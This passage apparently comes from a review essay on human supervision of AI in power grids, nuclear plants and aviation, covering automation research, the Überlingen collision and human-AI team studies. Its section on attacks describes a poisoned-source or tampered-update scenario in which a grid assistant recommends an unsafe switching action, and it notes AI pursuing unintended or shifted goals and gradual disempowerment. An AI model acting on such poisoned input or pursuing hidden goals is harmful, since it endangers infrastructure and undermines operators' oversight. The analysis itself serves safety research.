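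| Who fixes the deadline? | The engineers who set the relay that will disconnect the line | The relay engineers, and whoever decided when authority passes to the AI | The relay engineers |
| Who can veto the action? | The operator, by withholding approval | The operator, until the command goes out | Engineers, through limits they wrote beforehand. The operator can suspend the AI but may be too late for this action |
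| Who can change the software? | The vendor, and the company if its contract allows | The same people | The same people, and regular retraining may change it too |

The Sheridan–Verplank scale would record the change in the operator's veto, which is important, but not that the same people control the goal and the software throughout. If a company became nervous about AI-centred control and began to require human approval, the operator would gain a veto, but the penalty would still be €3,000. The software would still propose opening the line, and the operator would have to notice that a better option was available.

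The scale also doesn't capture differences between companies at the same level. Two companies may both require operators to approve every switching action. One can read the formula, change the penalty and refuse an update, while the other receives recommendations from a program that it can't inspect and that the vendor can alter overnight. The operators have the same formal authority, but the second company has given much more of the decision to its vendor.

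The critics' case is weaker if they mean that the operator's part is only for show, since the operator may know about a repair crew that the person who chose the penalty couldn't have foreseen. In aviation, too, pilots would have much less to do if designers had settled everything in advance. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, said in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026) that something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and that pilots typically deal with it quietly as part of the job.

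Pritchett argues for interdependence, in which designers plan how people and machines will work together instead of giving each a separate list of functions. The machine should report what it is doing and why, detect when it is near its limits, and request help. For the overloaded line, it could tell the operator that it ranks opening the line first because the penalty is low, and that paying the power stations would leave more margin. This would make the operator's veto more effective. Pritchett admits that such a system is harder to design than an independent one. Interdependence would improve the operator's position, but the designer would still influence the decision by defining what counts as near the limit.

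Learned controllers also complicate the critics' case. The developers of the Yokkaichi controller chose its score and its simulator, but not the unfamiliar valve movements it learned. Developers can shape such a controller's behaviour without choosing its specific actions, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they gain all the authority the operator loses.

### What managers decide without touching the software

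Managers can shift authority between operators and an AI by changing the number of staff. Suppose the AI opens the line only if the operator hasn't chosen a remedy in time. With two operators on shift, 5% of answers come too late, so the AI makes 5% of the decisions. If the company cuts the shift to one operator and late answers rise to 40%, the AI makes eight times as many decisions, though nobody has changed the software or the written rules. These figures are invented, but a company could calculate its own from its logs.

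Saving on staff is a common reason to automate. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a US Navy programme that was at first based on the belief that more autonomous machines would let the Navy run large ships with smaller crews. They object that automation changes people's work and doesn't always reduce the number of people needed, because someone still has to set the machine's goals and monitor it. They also cite what David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems: when technology makes a task easier, organisations tend to use the improvement to demand more work at a faster pace.

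The rules for consulting a person can also move authority. Cheng and Cheng propose putting these rules in a separate component that many AI agents share. It would specify when to ask a person, whom to ask, what that person may do and how the request reaches them. This makes the rules easier to find and audit. But someone could also take hundreds of decisions away from people at once by raising one risk threshold, so a company should control changes to this component as strictly as changes to the AI.

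### Who is in control during an attack

Unlike designers and managers, an attacker doesn't belong to an organisation that the infrastructure company chose to deal with. *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, examines who controls the outcome when a system is under stress or an attacker has compromised it (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). It covers general-purpose AI, such as language models and the agents built on them, in sectors including energy, water and transport. It concludes that authority on paper may not give anyone effective control during an incident.

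They describe four ways the two can diverge. Operators may rely too heavily on the AI. The AI may pursue its stated objective in a way its operators never intended. It may behave well in training but pursue a different goal in unfamiliar conditions. Or it may act faster than people can check. Someone decided the objective and the training before the operator's shift began, which fits the critics' argument.

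In the review's scenario, a grid company uses a vendor's AI assistant to help with incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant consults manuals, past incident reports and vendor notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, or with an update to the model, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The action puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery.

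The operator always had the authority to refuse, but the attacker in effect chose the action, with unintended help from whoever decided which documents the assistant should trust. The operator's approval would offer little protection here unless the operator also checked a source the attacker hadn't reached.

The scenario is illustrative, not a real attack. Thapa and colleagues screened 250 records and kept 226. They assigned 40 of these to control authority, 157 to new capabilities for attack and defence, and 23 to failures that spread between systems, and a record could count under several headings. They warn that these numbers measure how much public literature covers a subject, not how often incidents happen or how much each subject matters in practice. The count for spreading failures is low partly because these are hard to observe. The review gives good reasons to take the loss of effective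 control seriously, but doesn't estimate how common it is.

### Many control rooms, one supplier

If several companies use the same model, the people who maintain it influence all of their control rooms. A fault or an attack at the supplier can then reach many companies at once, even if their physical networks aren't connected.

A company could miss this when it assesses its own risk. In an invented example, five grid companies each face a 1% chance per year that their AI receives a seriously flawed update. If they use five unrelated suppliers, the chance that all five receive one in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If they share a supplier and install every update, the chance is one in a hundred. In both cases, each company's own risk is 1% a year, and the five together average one flawed installation every 20 years. But with a shared supplier they all fail together, so none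 can count on help from its neighbours. Only someone who looks at all five, such as a regulator, is likely to see the difference.

Sharing a supplier has advantages too. A large vendor can afford specialists that a small water company can't, and when it finds a flaw it can correct it for every customer. The danger is greatest when everyone installs an update on the same day. Companies could reduce it by staggering their updates, so that a flaw shows up in one control room before it reaches the rest, though this would delay urgent security fixes.

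A company can also struggle to find out what it depends on. Thapa and colleagues cite work which found that contracts can prevent a thorough investigation of a vendor's model, and that some vendors don't disclose where the AI features in their products came from. Developers are working on tools to list an AI system's components in an inventory called an AI bill of materials, but the tools are immature. Even a complete inventory would show only where each part came from and whether anyone had altered it, so the company would still have to test how the system behaves.

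Employees can bring in vendors that the company never chose. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without approval, for example to troubleshoot equipment or write code. An engineer who asks a public chatbot to suggest a relay setting has brought another vendor into the decision, and the company may have no record of it. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving staff approved alternatives, because a ban may only lead them to hide the practice.

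### How sensible delegations can add up

Each of these transfers can look reasonable when somebody makes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such steps across a whole society could cause people to lose their influence without anyone having chosen that result. The paper is about economies, cultures and states, so applying its argument to control rooms extends it.

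Kulveit and colleagues first explain why these large systems serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army and civil service, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI does more of the work, this need weakens and people have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can become less responsive to their citizens.

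Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to competitors that delegate more to AI, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Once employers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it. This process may move the system as a whole away from what people want, even if no AI is hostile and every AI does exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use the wealth they gain from AI to influence governments that might otherwise step in, much as the tobacco industry once lobbied against the public interest. State support for people who have lost their income to AI would also make them more dependent on a state that has less need of their taxes. Laws that require human oversight would help for a time, but the more profit companies lose by complying, the stronger the incentive to get round those laws.

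An infrastructure company might similarly start with AI forecasts, then let AI buy reserves, review maintenance requests and finally switch lines, with a good business case for each step. The committee that approves a step compares it with the previous arrangement, and may never ask whether the company could still manage without the vendor. As filings become more complicated, the regulator might also start using AI to review them.

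However, most companies that run a transmission grid or a water network have no local competitor. They won't lose customers to a rival that delegates more to AI, so the competitive pressure in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker for them than for an ordinary business. Owners and regulators still press them to cut costs, but a regulator that wants them to keep more operators can let them charge customers for the extra staff.

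### Whether people can take the authority back

The main reply to the argument about slow erosion is that people can usually withdraw what they have delegated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and the authority itself. Under the paper's definition, permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, so dependence on AI isn't enough. People also don't have to supervise every action to keep meaningful influence. The paper grants, however, that individually reasonable delegations could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions.

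Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues more directly. Jedlička argues that in their account every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies have provoked resistance and conflict that changed their course. Local protests, strikes or a new law after a serious blackout could do the same for AI in infrastructure. The criticism is fair for any forecast that treats the outcome as nearly inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would come early enough or succeed. Jedlička offers the historical comparisons mainly as illustrations.

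A harder problem is whether people would know when to withdraw authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that democracies can safely delegate to bodies such as central banks and regulatory agencies because legislatures and voters can monitor them, judge their performance and revoke their powers. If an AI understood its supervisors far better than they understood it, that monitoring could fail even though they kept the legal right to revoke its authority. A regulator might have the power to switch off a grid controller but never have a good enough reason to use it, because its only evidence came from the controller.

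Withdrawal can also become too expensive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost too much for institutions to rationally attempt it. The paper does not locate this threshold for any real system. It also warns that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions may make matters worse if they reassure the public and so let institutions delegate more.

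The reply from reversibility is convincing as long as people can exercise the power to withdraw, and this can be checked for a single company. The contract should let the company refuse an update, restore an earlier version, read and change the objective, and move its data to another supplier. The regulator needs its own right to order the AI's suspension, and some evidence of the AI's performance that doesn't come from the vendor. The company also has to keep a fallback and people who can run it. It could test part of this every year by restoring an earlier version of the software on a quiet day and recording how long that took, whose permission was needed and what stopped working.

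## Whether supervisors notice errors and intervene in time

A company can have full authority to stop its AI and still depend on one operator noticing that something is wrong. People who trust human override think operators usually will notice, while those who consider it nominal think automation itself makes noticing harder. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from process plants and aircraft to argue that automation can add to the problems with human operators that designers hope to remove.

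### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they can't automate, which are often the hardest, and loses the easier work that provided practice. When the process goes wrong, the operator who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and more to do.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions. Someone out of practice tends to overshoot and set the process swinging around its target. They then can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own corrections caused the swings, and they have to do extra work to undo the corrections.

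Learning the plant's current state also takes time. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching and must act within a minute has to decide without that knowledge.

Experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to do this monitoring, but someone must still notice when an alarm stops working. A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

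Good automation can also hide a fault. If a water tank starts to leak, the level controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate for the leak.

If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person can, an operator cannot verify those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

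Bainbridge's paper is an argument with almost no data of its own, but *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, cites reviews from 2012 and 2018 that found many of the ironies still unresolved. The 2018 review also noted that aviation had become safer as people learned to deal with them, which suggests that a company can manage these hazards and that supervision need not fail. The ironies will matter more as routine work disappears. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026) describes future reactor operators who may take few manual actions in normal running and will rely entirely on displays to detect trouble.

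### Out of the loop in the laboratory

People who have not been controlling a system are slower to notice that something is wrong and less able to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task to different degrees for students and then made the automation fail. Students with more automation had poorer situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on, and did worse when they had to take over. Intermediate levels of automation looked like the best compromise.

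That was a single task in a single laboratory. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a broader finding from a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of one function or takes on a later function. In an example from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that identifies a specific problem has a higher degree of automation than a general warning light, and a system that also advises what to do has a higher degree still.

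The experiments measured such different things that the researchers compared only rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, counting two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to +1:

Tau = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

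If people in an experiment with three degrees of automation cope equally well with a failure at the two lower degrees and worse at the highest, one of the three pairs of conditions is tied on performance. In the other two pairs, performance is worse at the higher degree of automation, so tau is (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.82.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
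|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and hurt when it stopped. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The harm seemed greatest when a machine went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In six experiments on this change, the average was +0.68 for routine performance. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, where the average was −0.90. This is some reason to leave the choice of action to the operator, as TenneT's GridOptions does, but two experiments are limited evidence.

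The averages have other limits. Tau measures only the direction of an effect, not its size, so a one-second delay in recovery counts the same as a one-minute delay, and a company can't use it to estimate response times. The automation in the experiments also broke down completely, which forced people to take the task back. Someone supervising an AI more often has to notice that a system has gone wrong while it is still running and looks normal. Most participants were also students.

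### Licensed crews at a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among professionals. Eight licensed crews of three operated a full nuclear power plant simulator with software that helped them carry out operating procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, from doing every step by hand to leaving most of the work to the software. During a test of the pressure relief system, one relief valve stuck open, and the crew were supposed to close a second valve to stop the loss of pressure. Later events in the scenario exposed the same fault again.

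Contrary to expectations, Jamieson and Skraaning found that the crews' situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test. The valve failed, but the software that helps operators manage faults kept working, and it might well have improved their response. They also object to the measure of awareness, a questionnaire after each scenario about which plant readings had been important. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The researchers didn't measure routine performance, so they couldn't have seen a trade-off, and eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. The operators also reported feeling more out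 of the loop as automation increased.

The objection about numbers is weaker now, because a reanalysis that added two more scenarios had much more statistical power and still found no effect on response time or task performance. The objection to the questionnaire still seems right, since supervisors need to know the plant's current state. The objection about the valve is harder to settle. The software couldn't continue its procedure while the valve was stuck, so from the operators' point of view the automation had stopped being useful, even though nothing inside it had broken.

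Jamieson and Skraaning have put the result in different categories. Their earlier article, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, lists what appears to be the same experiment and classifies its performance result under routine work. In 2020 they presented it as performance during a failure. Both labels are defensible because the word "failure" is ambiguous.

The same article makes a stronger point about who took part in the earlier research. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used people other than students. With the nuclear crews added, the results look like this:

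| Participants | Setting | Routine performance as automation increased | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff working outside their speciality | Commercial simulator | Worse | No clear change |
| Active-duty military staff | Laboratory simulator with a futuristic task | No clear change | No clear change |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity simulator | No clear change | No clear change |
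| Airline pilots | Full simulator | Better | Not measured |
| Licensed nuclear crews | Full simulator | No clear change | Better |

This differs sharply from the clear pattern in the full set. A student may have had a few hours of practice, while professionals have years of experience with the system, written procedures and colleagues who may catch what they miss. Any of these advantages could protect a crew from the out-of-the-loop problem.

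But the table doesn't show that they do. Of the four earlier experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured how people performed by hand after the automation failed. Its 20 controllers did slightly worse with an unreliable conflict-detection aid than without it, but the difference could easily have been chance. So the meta-analysis provides little evidence about professionals, and the nuclear experiment, which did test them, didn't make the automation fail. The two sides disagree less about the facts than the tone of their articles suggests.

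Whether supervisors notice errors and intervene in time may depend as much on the kind of failure as on the kind of person. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly weakens predictions of how people will respond. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) separates elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones, in which the automation may work exactly as intended but on bad sensor data, outside the conditions its designers planned for, or against another automatic system. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents were systemic failures, in which the flight-control software worked as its designers intended but on unreliable input, and the pilots could not control it.

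A grid company is likely to worry most about systemic failures in an AI because they are harder to notice than a power loss. The AI's screen goes blank when it loses power, but if it balances the grid with a faulty solar forecast, it keeps issuing commands that look sensible.

### The error with a green tick

Automation bias matters most in these quiet failures, because the operator has to doubt a machine that shows no sign of trouble. People may overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it. The most relevant experiment comes from Halden, a Norwegian research centre with a simulated nuclear control room. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) describes software that checks whether the plant meets the conditions for each step of a procedure, then displays a green tick if it does or a red cross if it doesn't. The researchers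 made some of these marks wrong.

Unlicensed operators tested at a training centre noticed the false red crosses but missed the false green ticks. This is understandable, because a red cross stops the work and makes somebody look at the plant, while a green tick encourages the operator to move on. The false tick is the more dangerous mistake, and many control-room tools produce something like it. When CAISO's assistant finds no problem with a maintenance request, for example, it in effect gives the request a green tick.

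In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, by contrast, the crew checked everything, because the plant's rules for conducting operations required it and their training had made it a habit. This result favours human supervision, but the evidence is thin, since Bye gives no sample sizes and writes of "the crew" in the singular.

Checking everything also takes effort. Bye mentions a 2014 study in which the confirmation tasks in computerised procedures increased the shift supervisor's workload. A crew can check each step of an emergency procedure because the steps are written for people to follow at their own pace, but an operator can't check every command from an AI that sends a new set every few minutes.

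Bye also reports that crews took 400 to 1,000 seconds (roughly 7 to 17 minutes) to diagnose simulated accidents in a standard version, and 600 to 2,600 seconds (roughly 10 to 43 minutes) in a more complex one. How well a crew reasoned together had almost no correlation with diagnosis time in the standard version (0.01), but in the complex version, crews that reasoned together better tended to diagnose faster (−0.60).

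These times don't transfer directly to a grid or a railway, but they suggest caution about any design in which an operator has to find the cause of an unfamiliar problem in less than five minutes. Recent trials of AI in control rooms have not yet provided comparable evidence. TenneT's 2025 user test, for instance, included no poor recommendations for operators to catch.

### Two instructions above Überlingen

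Noticing a danger is not enough if nobody has settled whose instruction takes priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both.

One controller in Zurich was working at two desks while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen, and the main telephone lines were out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and tried to call Zurich, but couldn't get through. Both aircraft carried collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

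| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems warn their crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller, who has just noticed the conflict, tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The systems tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are descending, but the controller doesn't register it |
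| 8 | The Tupolev's system tells its crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew heard both instructions, discussed the contradiction and followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late to guarantee a safe distance, and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against their collision-avoidance system's advice. The investigators also identified underlying causes. Managers in Zurich had for years tolerated a single controller on duty at night while the other rested. The international rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory, so a crew could find support for following either the controller or the system.

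The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in November 2003, before the final report. Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system's instruction even if it contradicts the controller's. Later software was better at reversing its advice when one aircraft did not comply, and European rules required airliners to carry this software by the end of 2015.

The new rule gives a machine priority over a person, but only for a few seconds and one manoeuvre. This is justified because the two systems had coordinated their advice and the controller did not know what it was, so a crew that obeyed the controller acted against the plan the other crew was following. The same could happen if AI systems at two neighbouring grid companies coordinated a plan to reroute power and one operator, seeing only half of it, reversed it. An override is safest where the operator can see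 what else depends on the action. Where that is impossible, the company has to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority, and drill its staff until they follow the rule without discussion.

### What the remedies achieve

Companies mention training people on failures more often than any other remedy. In laboratory studies, people often miss the first failure of a system they have come to trust and do better with later ones, which suggests that experiencing a failure in training would help. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis gave people this kind of training, so its averages may underestimate how well-prepared staff would perform. But trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions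 and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Bainbridge wanted alarms for anything that people must notice quickly, even "alarms on alarms", but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. She gave no measurements of how much better design would help. Her most useful advice for AI is that automatic systems should fail obviously and should detect unusual movements as well as readings outside their limits. In the leaking tank example, an alarm on the position of the inlet valve would sound long before an alarm on the water level.

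The evidence on explanations is mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested displays that show operators what the automation is doing. The displays had the expected benefits when they showed the automation of individual components, but a third experiment did not find these benefits for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. An AI that plans and executes a sequence of switching actions is closer to procedure automation, so the support for explanations is weakest for the kind of system where companies would most like to rely on them.

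Keeping operators involved in choosing the action has the largest measured effect, though the evidence comes from only two experiments. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time on every shift, which would help with the longer-term loss of skill as well. But involvement can make performance worse. In a 1980 study she cites, operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Operators need a real part of the work, and the machine has to take over some other part.

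Nylin and colleagues propose that automation should ask the human controller for input before it reaches its limits. In their scenario, an automated air traffic system finds two aircraft on conflicting courses. The shortest solution would take one of them too close to the next sector, which only a human controller can arrange with the neighbouring controllers. The system therefore asks for permission when the controller has time to consider it and the aircraft can still turn. If the controller doesn't give permission, the aircraft can take a longer route in the other direction. This avoids an abrupt handover, but it would not have helped the operators with the false green ticks, because their software had not detected a problem. The proposal was developed with a scripted simulation, which can show when the question should appear but not how a busy controller would respond.

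A second person can also help if they stay out of the work. Some nuclear crews include a shift technical advisor, who is supposed to give independent advice. Bye reports that advisors often became another member of the team, took on tasks from the supervisor and did not improve the crew's general performance. Advisors seemed to have a better overview when they sat in another room and watched the crew on video. This was an observation, not a measured result, and Halden planned an experiment to test it.

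None of these remedies has a measured effect large and reliable enough for a company to base its safety case on. The most promising combination is probably a trained habit of checking the few actions that could do serious harm, together with an automatic monitor that has its own sensors. The Halden follow-up gives some support for the checking habit, and the monitor doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

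### Unannounced failures for working crews

The disagreement would largely end if researchers tested working crews in a full simulator with an AI that was faulty, without telling them about the fault. The crews should have their usual colleagues, procedures and distractions, and should have used the AI long enough to trust it. The fault should be hard to spot, such as a plausible switching plan based on a stuck sensor, because nobody doubts that operators will notice a blank screen. A comparison group would face the same bad data with an AI that only analyses the situation and leaves the choice of action to them.

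The difficulty is the number of crews. Each crew can be surprised only once, because after the first failure they will look for another. If a share *m* of all crews would miss the failure, the chance that *n* crews in a row catch it is:

Chance that all catch it = (1 − m)ⁿ

Even if all eight crews in a study catch a failure, many other crews might miss it. If 30% of crews would normally miss it, all eight would still catch it about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). To be reasonably sure that fewer than 5% of crews would miss it, researchers would need to test 59 crews and see no misses, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

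No laboratory tests that many crews. According to *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), one licensed crew took part in studies at the Halden simulator in 2022 and seven in 2023. At seven crews a year, testing 59 would take more than eight years. Skraaning describes a programme at Halden, planned to run until 2026, that tests operators individually on systemic failures in a smaller simulator. This makes participants easier to find, but it leaves out the colleagues who might notice what one person misses, and teamwork mattered a great deal in Halden's complex scenarios.

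Infrastructure companies could collect the data, because many already send their crews to simulators for regular training. If ten companies each added the same unannounced failure to six regular training sessions, they would have results from 60 crews within a training cycle. Crews would have to keep the failure secret until the last session, and some would still be suspicious because people expect problems in a simulator. Their suspicion would make the results slightly too favourable to human supervision, so a poor result would be more convincing.

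The researchers should record when each crew first doubted the AI, when they acted and whether the action was right, then compare those times with the last moment when acting would have helped. They should also include sessions in which the AI's advice is correct but looks odd, because a crew that overrides everything unusual would catch every failure but still endanger the grid. If nearly all crews catch the quiet failure in time and don't override the sound advice, a regulator can treat their override as a safeguard for that kind of action. If a third of them miss the failure, the company needs an automatic safeguard there, even if its procedures give the operator final authority.

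## How people, AI and combinations of the two perform

An operator who catches some of an AI's mistakes may still make decisions worse overall by also overruling the AI when it is right, so knowing how often operators notice errors isn't enough to tell whether they help. People who want to keep an operator involved usually also claim that a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone, and that people can cope with events unlike those the AI learned from, while the AI fails.

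### Teams against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the first claim in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling earlier experiments. They searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only experiments that measured how well people performed alone, the AI performed alone and the two performed together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many had several conditions or measures of success.

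Researchers often ask only whether people do better with AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared each team with whichever of the two did better alone, because anyone free to choose would otherwise just use the better one. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which, apart from a small correction for sample size, is:

g = (team's average score − comparison group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

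The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread, so a g of 0.5 puts the team's average half a standard deviation ahead.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
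| The same, for choices among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for open-ended creative work | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but the team usually did worse than its better member alone. Teams outperformed their better member where that was the person, and did worse where it was the AI. Teams also gained in creative work, but this could be chance, since only 34 comparisons concerned it. Most control-room decisions look more like choosing among set options than creative work, though planning how to restore a grid after a blackout involves some of both.

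In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The averages therefore mainly reflect human approval and provide very little evidence about hybrid control. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their teams did slightly better than the person or the AI alone (+0.22), but three experiments are far too few to rely on. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

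The average may not apply directly to a grid. The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them, and the participants included doctors, students and people paid for small online tasks. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because in a small experiment the partner that did better alone may have done so partly by luck. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to exclude tasks that neither partner can do alone. Some switching problems may be like this, if only the AI can search the options and only the operator can arrange the result with a neighbouring company.

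### How a person makes a better machine worse

In one of the experiments, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer before deciding 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

Reversing a small share of the AI's answers at random is enough to produce this loss. Suppose the AI judges 1,000 reviews and gets 730 right and 270 wrong. A person who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones then reverses 9% of all the answers at random. This corrects about 24 wrong answers but spoils about 66 right ones, leaving 688 right, or 69%. The real participants may have gone wrong in some other way, but they could have lost four percentage points without being stubborn or careless.

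The same researchers used the same design to test how well people identify birds in photographs, with an AI of the same accuracy. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. They presumably knew enough about birds to see when the AI was wrong.

For any task with two possible answers, the result depends on three numbers:

Team accuracy = a − (a × f) + (1 − a) × h

If *a* is the AI's accuracy, and a person reverses a share *f* of its right answers and a share *h* of its wrong ones, the team beats the AI alone only if h ÷ f is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the person has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the person has to be more than 49 times as likely. So a supervisor with the same reversal rates may improve on the accuracy of a mediocre AI but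 reduce that of a good one.

This arithmetic gives every error equal weight, which a grid company shouldn't do. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including people may be worthwhile even where AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare errors that do great harm. Suppose an operator can approve or reject each of the AI's switching plans, and carrying out a bad plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. With the 98% AI, the operator needs to be only about five times as likely to reject a bad plan as a sound one for approval to reduce harm overall. That seems achievable for an experienced operator with time to look. This is a reason to require approval for the few actions that could do serious damage, but not for the hundreds that couldn't.

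### The same pattern with newer AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classifies or predicts, and all of it dates from before mid-2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone limited their new analysis to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The first release covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons and has almost no overlap with the earlier set.

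Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 when the experiments that fit the overall pattern worst are excluded.

The new results are more favourable to hybrid control. Teams did better against both benchmarks when people and AI divided the work. They also showed larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, which the earlier analysis hadn't found. Both results are tentative, since Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The automated reading of papers is a smaller concern, because an AI model from a different company agreed with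 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes taken from the 30 papers it checked.

Even this analysis lags behind the technology, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers and peer review takes time. If the newest models outperform people at a given task by more than the models studied did, the pattern in both analyses suggests that adding a person will reduce accuracy more. This is a guess, because nobody has yet measured those tasks, and a licensed operator who has run the same grid for 20 years is very different from the average study participant.

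### Trials on grids, railways and airspace

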